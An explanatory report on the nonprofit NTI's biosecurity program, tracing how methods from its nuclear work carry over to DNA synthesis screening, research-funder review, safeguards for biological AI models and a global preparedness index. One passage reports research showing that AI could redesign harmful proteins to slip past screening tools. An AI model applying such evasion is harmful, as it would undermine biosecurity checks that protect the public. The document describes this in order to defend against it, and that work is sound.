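# NTI bio's theory of change for reducing global catastrophic biological risks

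## What NTI bio is trying to do, and what it took from NTI's nuclear work

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a nonprofit organisation in Washington that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. Its biosecurity program, formally called Global Biological Policy and Programs, is known as NTI bio. The program tries to prevent biological catastrophe by getting others to act, including ministers, diplomats, research funders and managers of biotechnology firms. An organisation's "theory of change" is its account of how its activities should lead, step by step, to the result it wants. NTI bio's theory borrows heavily from methods that NTI first tried in its work on nuclear weapons and nuclear fuel.

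### From Turner and Nunn to Jake Jordan

Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, and Sam Nunn, a former Democratic senator from Georgia, announced NTI on 8 January 2001. Turner promised $50 million a year for five years. Nunn called that sum "small potatoes" compared with the problem (Disarmament Diplomacy, *Nuclear Threat Initiative Launched*, 2001), but he thought NTI could find niches and act as a catalyst. The founders disagreed about the goal. Turner wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, while Nunn had spent decades in the Senate learning what governments would accept. According to NTI's *The Legacy of Ted Turner*, they agreed to work step by step without first settling whether to seek abolition.

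NTI began working on biology early. In 2004 it paid for a US National Academies study that named seven kinds of experiment that deserve careful review before anyone starts them. Jake Jordan, writing for NTI (2026), credits that list with shaping American oversight of dual-use research, which is legitimate research whose results could also be used to cause harm. Nuclear work still dominated until 2017, when Beth Cameron arrived to expand the biological side. She had run global health security and biodefence at the White House. Before that, according to NTI's *Beth Cameron, PhD*, she was an office director for Cooperative Threat Reduction, a Pentagon program that grew out of a 1991 law Nunn co-wrote to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons.

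Cameron left to rebuild her old White House office under President Biden. Jaime Yassif, a biophysicist who had joined NTI in 2019, later became vice president and stepped down at the end of 2025. She too had worked on Cooperative Threat Reduction at the Pentagon, and then on biosecurity grants at the funder Open Philanthropy. Jordan took over in March 2026. He is a chemical engineer who spent almost a decade supporting DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He also helped start NTI's work on safeguards for biotechnology while he was there from 2018 to 2020. So two of the three people who have shaped the program had already worked on Cooperative Threat Reduction, the government effort on which NTI's founding ideas are based.

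NTI bio has a small budget. It spent $4.85 million in 2025, 21 percent of NTI's total of $23.2 million, according to NTI's *2025 Impact Report* (2026). The two main nuclear programs spent $3.6 million and $3.2 million. NTI accepts no money from the US government. With under $5 million a year, NTI bio can't buy vaccines or police laboratories, so it needs other people's money and authority to achieve anything on a large scale.

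### Which disasters count

NTI's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* defines a global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR) as a biological risk of unprecedented scale that could damage civilisation enough to undermine its long-term potential. COVID-19 did not obviously meet this definition. Even the Black Death arguably did not, because Europe recovered after losing 30 to 50 percent of its population. That figure is cited in *Nuclear Threat Initiative's Global Biological Policy and Programs*, an assessment by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving.

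NTI also uses a wider term, "high-consequence biological event", for a very damaging outbreak that may be natural, accidental or deliberate and may or may not reach the scale of a GCBR. It gives no death toll for either term. NTI's *Biological*, the program's front page, describes a threat that "could kill millions and cost trillions". That level of harm is close to COVID-19's and far short of ending civilisation's prospects.

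What work belongs in the program depends on the choice of term. Under the narrow definition, a project belongs only if it makes the very worst outcomes less likely, so helping a country contain cholera or Ebola would seem to fall outside the program. The wider definition also covers natural epidemics in their own right, along with a state's ordinary capacity to detect and treat disease. This is why the program includes both the Global Health Security Index, which scores 195 countries on preparedness, and work on engineered pathogens.

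NTI joins the two because, it argues, governments have proved unprepared for natural regional epidemics and are even less ready for a human-caused pandemic. The argument is sound in that the same laboratories and reporting systems have to detect both, but it does not show that spending on general preparedness does much against the extreme case. A country could become much better at handling familiar diseases and remain exposed to a pathogen that an expert had designed to evade its defences. The wider term is probably also politically useful, because a health minister may be more willing to work on the next epidemic than on the collapse of civilisation.

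### Stated aims, and the chain behind them

NTI has described its purposes in several ways over the years. In September 2020 it gave Founders Pledge four aims:

- to reduce the risk that a sophisticated person or group misuses biotechnology and causes catastrophic harm, on purpose or by accident;
- to find and speed up ways of preventing, investigating and responding to high-consequence events, including some far worse than COVID-19;
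- to address the reasons why states and other powerful actors might want biological weapons, and to make dual-use research more transparent between nations;
- to strengthen the political will of leaders in government and business.

The GCBR page lists three lines of effort. The first is persuading decision-makers to prioritize such risks. The second is creating forums to keep powerful actors from developing biological weapons and to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans those weapons and has no inspectors. The third is early detection and rapid response. Safeguards for biotechnology, which head the 2020 list, appear here only as one item under the work on weapons. The page is probably the older text, because it describes the Global Health Security Index, which came out in October 2019, as something NTI "is releasing." If so, safeguards moved up the agenda within about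 a year.

In an interview that NTI published in August 2026, Jordan said his team convenes the people who build biotechnology and the people who govern it, tests promising ideas, and writes "playbooks" for others to use. He said the team doesn't run a lab or serve as a regulator.

Put together, these statements imply a causal chain. What follows is a reconstruction, since NTI does not set out its reasoning in this form in any of them:

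1. Make the case to decision-makers that biological catastrophe deserves priority.
2. Convene the experts who understand a particular gap in protection.
3. Design a safeguard with them and pilot it.
4. Hand the safeguard to a body that will last.
5. Win its adoption by governments, funders and firms.

Each step rests on an assumption that could be false. Making the case helps only if leaders neglect the risk because they don't understand it, which is roughly NTI's diagnosis. If they understand it well enough but prefer to spend on things that voters notice, better information will not change their priorities much. NTI's favourite way of making the case is the tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through an invented crisis. At the Munich Security Conference in 2025, participants worked through a pandemic that an extremist group had engineered with the help of artificial intelligence,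 and they concluded that such misuse was a plausible near-term risk. Their conclusion is weak evidence that the exercise persuaded them, because people who accept an invitation to a biosecurity exercise are likely to be concerned already, and the organisers choose the scenario.

Convening works only if the participants control something and can agree on more than platitudes. NTI bio does attract people who control money. Its forum for research funders includes Wellcome, the Gates Foundation and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Its 2025 dialogue with Chinese experts, the first in person since 2018, produced a joint statement supporting mandatory screening of DNA orders. But the meeting was nongovernmental, so neither side had the power to require screening.

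The design step assumes that there is some point where a check can catch the danger without imposing too great a burden. Jordan's slogan is "Guardrails, not brakes", and he holds that well-designed rules let science move faster. That seems right for much of biotechnology, but some experiments may have no safe version, and guardrails are the wrong approach for those.

Handing over assumes the new body will find money and authority once its founder steps back. The main test so far is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent body in Geneva that NTI launched in 2024 and that now distributes a DNA screening tool NTI helped develop. Finally, adoption has to spread very widely, because a person who means harm can look for the one supplier that never joined. The checks also have to stop the people capable of causing a catastrophe, who may be better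 at evading them than the people they usually catch. This assumption is the hardest to test because such a catastrophe has never happened.

### Three nuclear precedents

NTI had already taken ideas through much of this process in its nuclear work, and Founders Pledge cites that record as one reason it trusts the biological program.

The World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS) most closely matches the chain. After the Chernobyl accident, nuclear power station operators set up an association to share safety lessons. Nobody had done the same for security, meaning protection against theft and sabotage. NTI developed the idea with the US Department of Energy and the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management, a professional society, and launched WINS in Vienna in September 2008. WINS started with about $6.1 million in funding. NTI committed $3 million with support from the Peter G. Peterson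 Foundation, the Department of Energy matched it, and Norway added $100,000 to help professionals from developing countries take part.

After ten years, WINS had more than 5,000 members in 139 countries and had published 36 guides to good practice, according to Nunn in *Remarks by Former Senator Sam Nunn*. He also cited a survey in which more than 80 percent of members credited WINS with improvements in their own security practices. These are good numbers for an idea that a nonprofit started, but the survey relied on members' own reports, and Nunn is a founder. They don't show how many thefts WINS prevented. In the same speech, Nunn asked, half in jest, for donations, because an independent body has to keep looking for grants.

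The nuclear fuel bank involved far more money. The plants that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so a country that builds one to secure its fuel supply could later use it to make material for a weapon. An international reserve of low-enriched uranium, which works in reactors but not in bombs, weakens the excuse for building the plant. In September 2006 Nunn offered the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) $50 million towards such a reserve, with backing from the investor Warren Buffett. NTI required that others contribute $100 million and that the IAEA approve the bank. According to NTI's later account, donors met the funding condition in 2009 and the IAEA gave its approval in 2010. The matching money came from the European Union, Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Norway, the United Arab Emirates and the United States.

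The IAEA then took over the work, which went slowly. The agency had to negotiate a legal framework with Kazakhstan, which hosts the bank, and transit agreements with China and Russia. Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational* reports that it also had to make the largest single purchase in its history. The IAEA dates the start of operations to 17 October 2019, when the first uranium arrived, thirteen years after the pledge. NTI says the bank opened in 2017, but only the storage building was ready then. The full stock of 90 tonnes is enough for one complete fuel load of a large reactor, or three partial reloads.

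As of August 2024, no country had asked to draw on the bank, the plant's operator said in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (2024). The bank is a reserve of last resort, so going unused does not make it a failure. Its value depends on whether any government decided against building an enrichment plant because the bank existed, and the lack of withdrawals cannot settle that. The episode does show that private money, offered on the right terms, can draw twice as much from governments and lead to an institution that an intergovernmental agency owns.

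NTI tried to influence governments by grading them in its Nuclear Security Index. It published the first edition with the Economist Intelligence Unit in January 2012, with the stated purpose of starting a discussion and encouraging governments to act. Physics Today reported at the time that no international organisation had the job of monitoring how well countries guarded their bomb material.

The index began by covering 32 countries with weapons-usable material. By 2020, the number with a kilogram or more had fallen to 22, where it remains today. NTI attributes the gains of those years to the Nuclear Security Summits, at which heads of government met between 2010 and 2016. In the 2023 edition, after the summits had ended, the median score of countries with such material fell for the first time. In September 2026, NTI (2026) reported a "dramatic deterioration" in Russia and the United States,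 which together hold 79 percent of the world's weapons-usable material. The US score fell further than any country's had between editions, mainly because the US nuclear regulator had lost some of its independence. Published scores can expose such a decline, but they give NTI no way to reverse it if the governments concerned don't care about their scores.

### Where the analogy holds and where it weakens

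NTI's role as a small outsider carries over best from its nuclear work. It started WINS and the fuel bank with modest sums, found richer partners, and left others to run them. The index is an exception, since NTI still produces it. Buffett said in 2002 that NTI had shown how private money could get governments to do more, and NTI repeated his words when he died in late 2026.

The nuclear approach is hard to apply to biology because the thing to be controlled is different. Weapons-usable nuclear material is scarce, hard to make, held mostly by states, and countable. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one explosive device, so an inspector can check records against the material in storage, and a government can say how much it has removed. NTI says an American program it helped bring about has removed or eliminated enough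 material for more than 200 bombs.

Biosecurity can't depend on guarding a known quantity of material, because pathogens multiply. Someone could take a drop from a freezer without visibly changing the stock and then grow as much as they need, so biology has no equivalent of the 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium. Hospitals, universities and companies keep dangerous organisms for good reasons, and people who know where to look can find them in nature. The knowledge is also widespread, and the price of made-to-order genes has fallen by several orders of magnitude. Nunn liked to say that nuclear security is only as strong as its weakest link. That is alarming with 22 countries holding weapons-usable nuclear material, but the problem is much worse in biology, where the links are thousands of private laboratories.

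Uranium enrichment and biology are both dual-use, but enrichment has a substitute and biology does not. The fuel bank offered that substitute, because a country that can rely on buying fuel has less need for its own enrichment plant.

Radioactive sources, the materials that hospitals and industry use for treatment and testing, may be a closer parallel. They can't make a nuclear explosion, but a terrorist could scatter them, and like pathogens they are kept in many ordinary workplaces. The record on securing them is less encouraging than the rest of the nuclear record. NTI's 2026 index found that most governments that had pledged to do so had not written their pledges into national law.

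NTI bio has adapted to some of this. It began its work on biotechnology safeguards in 2018 from the premise, in Jordan's words, that "no single actor could carry the burden". Since it cannot lock up the material, it tries to add checks at the points where a researcher needs something from somebody else, such as DNA from a manufacturer, a grant from a funder or access to a powerful design tool.

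## Safeguards for DNA synthesis, research funding and biological AI

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post. The service has sped up research in medicine and agriculture, but it could also supply part of a pathogen to someone who should not have it. In 2002, scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which made that danger hard to ignore. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the US response as a series of reactive steps. In the mid-2000s, private groups wrote screening software for companies to use voluntarily. The US government issued guidance in 2010. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group whose members hold most of the world market, has its own screening protocol.

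None of this was binding, and as late as 2024 no country legally required companies to screen their orders, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler, Carter and colleagues, 2024).

A company that screens DNA orders has to hire specialists or buy software, and pay someone to investigate flagged orders. The price of DNA keeps falling while the volume of orders rises, so screening takes up a growing share of what a company earns on each sale. A rival that doesn't screen can charge less and ship faster. Honest customers gain little from choosing a company that screens, because preventing an attack benefits everyone, including people who bought elsewhere. So a company may want the whole industry to screen but still have a commercial reason not to do it alone.

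### From a working group to free software

NTI bio worked on the problem through its Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction Initiative, which first met in October 2018. NTI argued that science was moving too fast for governments to oversee, so scientists were left to govern themselves and practices varied between countries. The initiative sought commitments from researchers, companies and investors, and set up five working groups in 2019.

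In 2020 an international group that NTI ran with the World Economic Forum proposed a free screening tool called the Common Mechanism, and a new international body to house the tool and get companies to use it. NTI therefore planned from the start to hand the tool over. Later that year it assembled a technical consortium with members from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America, who guided the design until 2023. Makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a customer's own laboratory, also took part.

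The software compares each order with a database of genes known to cause disease or produce toxins. It also finds the organism whose published DNA or proteins most resemble the order, and checks whether that organism is on international control lists. Dangerous bacteria share many genes with harmless ones, so the software then clears genes that do only routine work in a cell. A person at the company reviews whatever it flags. Full screening also checks whether the buyer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the order.

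The software is designed to address the reasons companies gave for not screening. It is free, and companies pay only for the computing. It runs on their own machines because customers' sequences can be valuable trade secrets and many contracts forbid sharing them. It flags only pathogens and toxins that regulators already list, so staff waste less time on false alarms. Some careful firms already screen more widely, and they can add their own databases.

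The Common Mechanism was made open source to solve a political problem. The US government had funded good screening tools, but much of the money came through defence and intelligence agencies, and export controls restricted who could have the results. A company in China or India had little reason to trust these tools. Anyone can read the Common Mechanism's code and confirm that it sends no data to a third party. Wheeler and colleagues include staff of NTI and IBBIS, so they are making the case for their own tool. Their paper convincingly explains why companies held back, but it was written before the public release and could not show that free software would change the companies' minds.

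### A home in Geneva

NTI argued for a new organisation rather than keeping the software or giving it to the industry. The industry's consortium, the IGSC, had no full-time employees and no money to maintain its own database of pathogens. NTI, as an American nonprofit, would have struggled to present itself as the neutral keeper of a global standard. NTI also made a broader case, citing its Global Health Security Index, which found that 94 percent of countries had no national oversight of dual-use research. NTI believed that no existing body worked solely on protecting the tools of modern biology from misuse.

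NTI (2024) launched IBBIS on 15 February 2024, at an event alongside the Munich Security Conference. Piers Millett became its first executive director, with thirteen advisers from twelve countries, including China, India and Pakistan. NTI had found donors to cover the initial running costs. The plan was for IBBIS to start with DNA and expand within three years, perhaps to research funders and scientific publishers. NTI had taken much the same approach with the World Institute for Nuclear Security.

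The tool has since improved, and companies use it. *Continued development of Commec*, a 2026 IBBIS funding appeal that uses the software's newer name, reports users in the United States, the European Union and China, including Dynegene, a large DNA manufacturer. Version 2.0, released in July 2026, runs a hundred times faster and needs a database a hundredth of the old size. IBBIS is also testing a version preinstalled on cheap refurbished computers for firms without much equipment. It had sent out one and had five more requests. These signs are encouraging, but a list of users doesn't show what share of the world's orders the software checks.

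*GCBR Organization Updates, June 2026* (Tessa and Anemone, 2026) reported that IBBIS's screening consortium had obtained formal liaison status with a technical committee of ISO, the international standards body. The consortium can now nominate experts, see working documents and propose new standards. Following an ISO screening standard would be voluntary, but a regulator or a large customer could make it a condition of doing business.

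Funding is the project's weak point. IBBIS had been paying for the software out of a general grant from its founding in 2023 and had never received a grant specifically for it. It warned that the project would go into maintenance mode in November 2026 without new funding, and asked for at least $206,000, about 4 percent of what NTI bio spent in 2025, mostly to keep one full-time developer and pay for computing. IBBIS acknowledged in its appeal that a free tool does not automatically spread fast, so it had also hired someone to promote adoption, with funding for six months.

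The software's project lead, Tessa Alexanian, has moved to Sentinel Bio, an American biosecurity nonprofit, to run its DNA security program. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out this target in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* the day after she joined, and add that they would give screening a lower priority if technology made it less robust than they had hoped. Alexanian still works in the field, but IBBIS has lost the person who led its main product. NTI's theory relies on lasting institutions to carry its ideas forward, but IBBIS was short of money for a single programmer within three years of its launch.

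### What Washington now requires

The White House issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. Laboratories that receive federal money for life science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesisers, only from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders to federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years.

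The Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research money in April 2024, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the scheme, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The main difference now is that NIST will write the standards and test whether screeners meet them. The earlier system relied largely on suppliers to attest to their own compliance, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

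Outside experts were mostly pleased. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) collects several reactions, drawing on reporting by Science magazine. Drew Endy of Stanford called the step from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he wasn't sure NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected the policy to make misuse harder, though he found some key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States. She called screening one tool among many and wanted more spent on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

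The policy's largest gap is that it won't bind a privately funded laboratory, a company or an individual, even after it takes full effect in October 2027. Jordan and his deputy, Hayley Severance, describe this gap in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. A supplier with only private customers can carry on as before. A later president could also rewrite the policy without asking Congress.

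The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would close the gap by having the Commerce Department write binding rules under which synthesis companies screen their orders and customers. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill in January, and NTI endorsed it. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A House counterpart, introduced on 31 August, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). Neither had passed by mid-November. Jordan and Severance now want the sponsors to combine the two bills and get them enacted early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the legislation.

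Europe has not finished its rules either. In December 2025, the European Commission published a draft Biotech Act, the main candidate for a binding European rule. National ministers reached a common position on the act's directive in June 2026, according to Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026), but The Munich Eye's *EU Faces Scrutiny Over Biotech Competitiveness Measures* reported that the act was still under debate in July.

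American rules may have some effect abroad before other governments act. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign suppliers who want American customers will have to meet American requirements, which could spread screening faster than diplomacy would. That seems plausible for large exporters, but the requirements would have little effect on firms that sell only in their home markets.

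### Did the voluntary norm lead to the law?

Voluntary screening clearly fell short. Over about twenty years, some companies stayed out and faced no penalty for doing so. According to Jordan and Severance, the White House policy acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete against others that skip safeguards. NTI has also changed its position. In 2018 it set out to help scientists and companies adopt better norms because governments couldn't keep up, but in 2026 it is asking Congress to regulate every supplier.

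Still, the norm made the law much easier to write and support. In welcoming the Senate bill, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) noted that many leading American firms already follow its standards, so legislators could start from rules that companies had shown to be workable. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Industries rarely ask for regulation, but firms that already paid for screening stood to gain from a law that made their rivals pay too, which explains much of the manufacturers' support.

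The drawback of that motive is that large companies may like a rule because small competitors can't afford to follow it. Hopkins lists this kind of regulatory capture among the risks. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) argues that uniform standards are the best protection against it, and cites a British estimate that screening yields about £3.50 in security benefits for each £1 spent. That ratio is uncertain because it depends on how likely an attack is and how often screening would stop one, and there is almost no data on either. The costs are easier to judge, and free software lowers them most for small firms.

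NTI's clearest contribution to the law is probably screening software that weakens the complaint that small companies can't comply. NTI did not invent screening, and many others also pressed for a mandate. Hopkins attributes the political momentum to national security concerns in both parties, industry support and biosecurity incidents. NTI's contribution will shrink if IBBIS can't maintain the software, since NIST plans to test screeners against standards that will change as threats do.

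### Review before the money arrives

Research funders can intervene earlier than DNA suppliers, before an experiment starts. The National Academies study that NTI funded in 2004 was based on the same idea, since its list of experiments let reviewers consider in advance what good or harm a result might make possible.

NTI later turned this into the Bio Funders Compact, which it launched with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international organisation that finances vaccine development. Before awarding a grant, funders use the compact to identify proposals that need extra safety and security review. NTI's forum for research funders met for the second time in May 2025. NTI also credits its 2018 initiative with getting scientific publishers to commit to checking papers for dual-use risks before release. These checks can keep dangerous details out of print, but they happen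 after the research is done.

Funders are in some ways easier to recruit than DNA synthesis companies. A foundation doesn't lose sales by asking difficult questions, and it usually has more applicants than it can support. It may lose a good scientist to a less demanding funder, which is a reason to get many funders to adopt the same practice.

The compact addresses a narrower danger than DNA screening does. Someone planning an attack is unlikely to submit the plan to a research foundation, so extra review is useful mainly against accidents and against well-meant research whose results others could misuse. These risks may be serious, because the scientists who win such grants are among the most capable in the world, but the compact can do little about a secret program with its own money.

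A growing list of signatories would be weak evidence that the compact works, since a funder could sign and still approve everything it would have approved anyway. Better evidence would be how many proposals funders changed or rejected after the extra review, and whether the rejected projects found money elsewhere.

As with DNA synthesis, safeguards for research funding began as voluntary good practice and are partly becoming government policy. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk life science research. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that it would hold funders accountable, along with researchers and their institutions, for evaluating and reporting such work, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

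### The same method, applied to AI

Biological AI models, built for tasks such as designing proteins, make screening harder because they can produce sequences unlike anything in nature. Researchers reported in Science that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that screening tools missed them. They also reported that a joint effort to fix the tools raised detection to 72 percent on average, and to 97 percent for the variants most likely to work.

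NTI's response is the AIxBio Global Forum, named for the overlap of AI and biology. It puts AI developers, biosecurity researchers and policymakers into working groups that design and test safeguards, much as the 2018 initiative did for biotechnology. It also publishes regular surveys of new capabilities and their risks.

NTI bio proposes a framework for managed access, in which a developer would decide who may use a powerful biological model, and on what terms, instead of publishing it for anyone to download or keeping it locked away. This is attractive for the few tools that could do serious harm, since a developer can't recall a model once people have copied it. But much of biology depends on free software that a graduate student in any country can run and modify, and vetting tends to favour people at famous universities. Developers would also face the same problem as DNA companies. If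 one lab restricts its model and another releases something similar, the first loses users and prevents very little.

NTI has also worked with the software company Lattice Automation on a prototype that attaches a record to each designed sequence, starting in the design software. The record stays with the sequence and describes how it was generated or modified. It is cryptographically signed so that a recipient can detect later tampering. A DNA company could then consider where an unfamiliar design came from as well as what it resembles.

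A valid signature can't establish that the designer had good intentions or that whoever made the record told the truth. The scheme would also be of little use while only a few laboratories took part, because most harmless orders would arrive without a record, so a missing one would be no reason for suspicion. If nearly all legitimate software produced such records, an order without one would stand out. The scheme therefore depends on wide adoption even more than ordinary screening does, since a single company can screen its own orders.

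These proposals are about as far along as the Common Mechanism was in its first years. That tool took nearly four years to go from proposal to launch, and the American rule that will require verified screening takes full effect three and a half years after the launch. AI developers may replace their models several times in that period, so a managed access framework that takes as long could be out of date before anyone has to follow it.

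The forum's newest working group began in the summer of 2026, with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, as NTI's partner. SecureBio, an American research nonprofit that builds biological tests for AI models, gives technical advice. The group is trying to standardise capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do in biology. At present, developers can test for the same danger with different questions and scoring, which makes their results hard to compare. A shared method would give governments and companies in China and the United States comparable results to discuss, though each developer would still have to decide what to do when a model scored too high.

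## Moving governments: a preparedness index, a treaty and an investigation body

NTI bio tries to influence governments directly by grading their preparedness, working to strengthen the treaty that bans biological weapons, and proposing a UN body to determine the source of unexplained outbreaks. Checks on DNA orders and research grants affect companies and scientists, but they can't make a health ministry prepare for an epidemic, and they would barely slow a government that had decided to build a biological weapon.

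### How the Global Health Security Index works

NTI created the Global Health Security Index with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit, which had also worked on NTI's Nuclear Security Index. Researchers answer a set of questions about each of 195 countries. The version that Harvard's Takemi Program describes has 171 questions. Based on the answers, each country gets a score from 0 to 100 in each of six categories, and its overall score is a weighted sum of these. Five categories cover prevention, detection, response, the health system and compliance with international norms. The sixth, "risk environment", covers wider conditions such as government effectiveness, inequality and infrastructure.

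The average score in 2021 was 38.9, and 178 countries scored below 50 on measures to prevent deliberate biological events. These measures count for fairly little in the total, so a country can earn a respectable score while doing almost nothing about engineered pathogens. *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic* lists the weights for the 2019 edition, in which biosecurity, biosafety and oversight of dual-use research together made up 46.6 percent of the prevention category, one of six categories.

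The researchers use only public information, so anyone can check a score, and a government that wants credit for a plan has to publish it. But a good plan earns points even if nobody has practised it, and a capable laboratory may earn none if nobody has written about it.

NTI and its partners expect a low published score to help a health minister make the case for funding to the finance ministry, show donors where money is missing, and let journalists and voters ask why their country does worse than its neighbours. This works only if the scores measure something that matters in an epidemic, which COVID-19 put to the test within months of the index's first edition.

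### Did the scores predict deaths from COVID-19?

The 2019 index ranked the United States as the best-prepared country and the United Kingdom second. *Toward better pandemic preparedness* (Patel and Sridhar, 2021) pointed out that two years later the United States had the highest reported COVID-19 death toll of any country, at more than 700,000.

Early statistical tests also found that the index did not predict how countries fared in the pandemic. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared countries' scores with their reported deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. Countries with higher scores tended to have slightly more deaths, with a correlation of 0.31 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Once the researchers adjusted for other differences between countries, the score no longer predicted death rates,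 but each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with a 10 percent higher death rate. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar conclusion about the mostly rich members of the OECD.

These tests relied on reported deaths, and a country with few laboratories and patchy death records will report few COVID-19 deaths even if many people die. High-scoring countries also tend to have older populations, and the first six months were a poor guide to the whole pandemic. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major EU countries and the United Kingdom over time. Higher scores were at first correlated with more deaths per head (0.52), but the correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020 and was negative (−0.55) by July 2021.

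Later studies used excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times), which don't depend on whether a doctor diagnosed COVID-19. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, covered 183 countries in 2020 and 2021. They divided each country's estimated excess deaths by the number it would have had if each age group had died at the same rate as in the United States, so a country with twice that number had a ratio of 2. Before this age adjustment, the index had no clear relationship with excess deaths. After it, the correlation was −0.39, and with income held constant, every five extra points on the index were associated with a ratio 0.21 lower.

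That result favours NTI, but several NTI employees co-wrote the study, and the finding depends on which estimates of excess deaths are used. Ledesma and colleagues used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle. When they substituted estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) or The Economist, the relationship disappeared. For low-scoring countries, the institute's estimates are generally two to three times as high as WHO's. Many of those countries have no reliable death records, so all three groups fill the gaps with statistical models. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two groups rely too heavily on official death counts. They may be right, but the main evidence for the index would then depend on modelled estimates of unrecorded deaths.

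*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* used a different method, correcting reported COVID-19 deaths for undercounting and age. Three hundred days after a country's first reported case, a 10 percent higher score was associated with about 10 percent fewer deaths, though the margin of error included no effect.

The most useful test of the index comes from New Zealand. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson compared 2019 scores, which the pandemic could not have influenced, with age-adjusted excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, allowing for national income and corruption. Among 142 countries and territories that aren't islands, ten extra points predicted 26.7 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 for a place that would otherwise have had 100. Among 47 islands, scores did not predict excess deaths. Islands averaged 59 excess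 deaths per 100,000, against 193 elsewhere, probably because many could close their borders. That ability added little to their scores.

Wealth may still explain much of the pattern. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covered 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Across all of them, countries with higher index scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the relationship was weaker within advanced and emerging economies taken separately. Jang, Choi and colleagues concluded that the index works better as a sign of a country's general capacity than as a predictor among similar countries. A modest effect is harder to detect in these smaller groups, so the study doesn't rule one out.

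The studies agree most on the risk environment category, which had the strongest link with lower mortality in both Ledesma's and Boyd's work. It was also the only category whose link held when Ledesma and colleagues switched to the WHO and Economist estimates. Government effectiveness, one small component of the category, had a correlation of −0.60 with their mortality ratio, stronger than that of the whole index. Well-run countries would be expected to do better, but a biosecurity program can't do much to change how well a country is run.

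So the index does measure something real, though much of that is whether a state functions. The Independent Panel's *Monitoring Pandemic Readiness* (2025) is more critical, arguing that the index misjudged key rich countries and undervalued some poorer ones. *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* cautions against judging the validity of such a measure by one pandemic's death toll. That caution applies especially to oversight of dual-use research, the part of the index closest to NTI bio's mission. This oversight had no significant correlation with COVID-19 mortality, and there was no reason to expect one, because it is meant to stop outbreaks from starting.

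### Does publishing scores make countries better prepared?

Even an accurate preparedness index changes nothing if governments ignore it. The best recent evidence that they pay attention comes from Africa, where officials and experts asked for a version suited to the continent after the 2021 edition. NTI and its partners published that version in July 2026, with funding from the Gates Foundation. It covers 54 countries with 190 questions, including new ones on climate and regional cooperation. Universities in Tunisia and South Africa checked the data.

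The average score for African countries rose from 32.4 in 2021 to 41.5, and 52 of the 54 countries improved by at least a point, according to the Africa Health Security Index's *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026). Scores for detection and reporting rose the most, by 20 points. The number of countries with an agency responsible for biosafety rules rose from one to twelve. South Africa's biosecurity score rose from 6 to 54.

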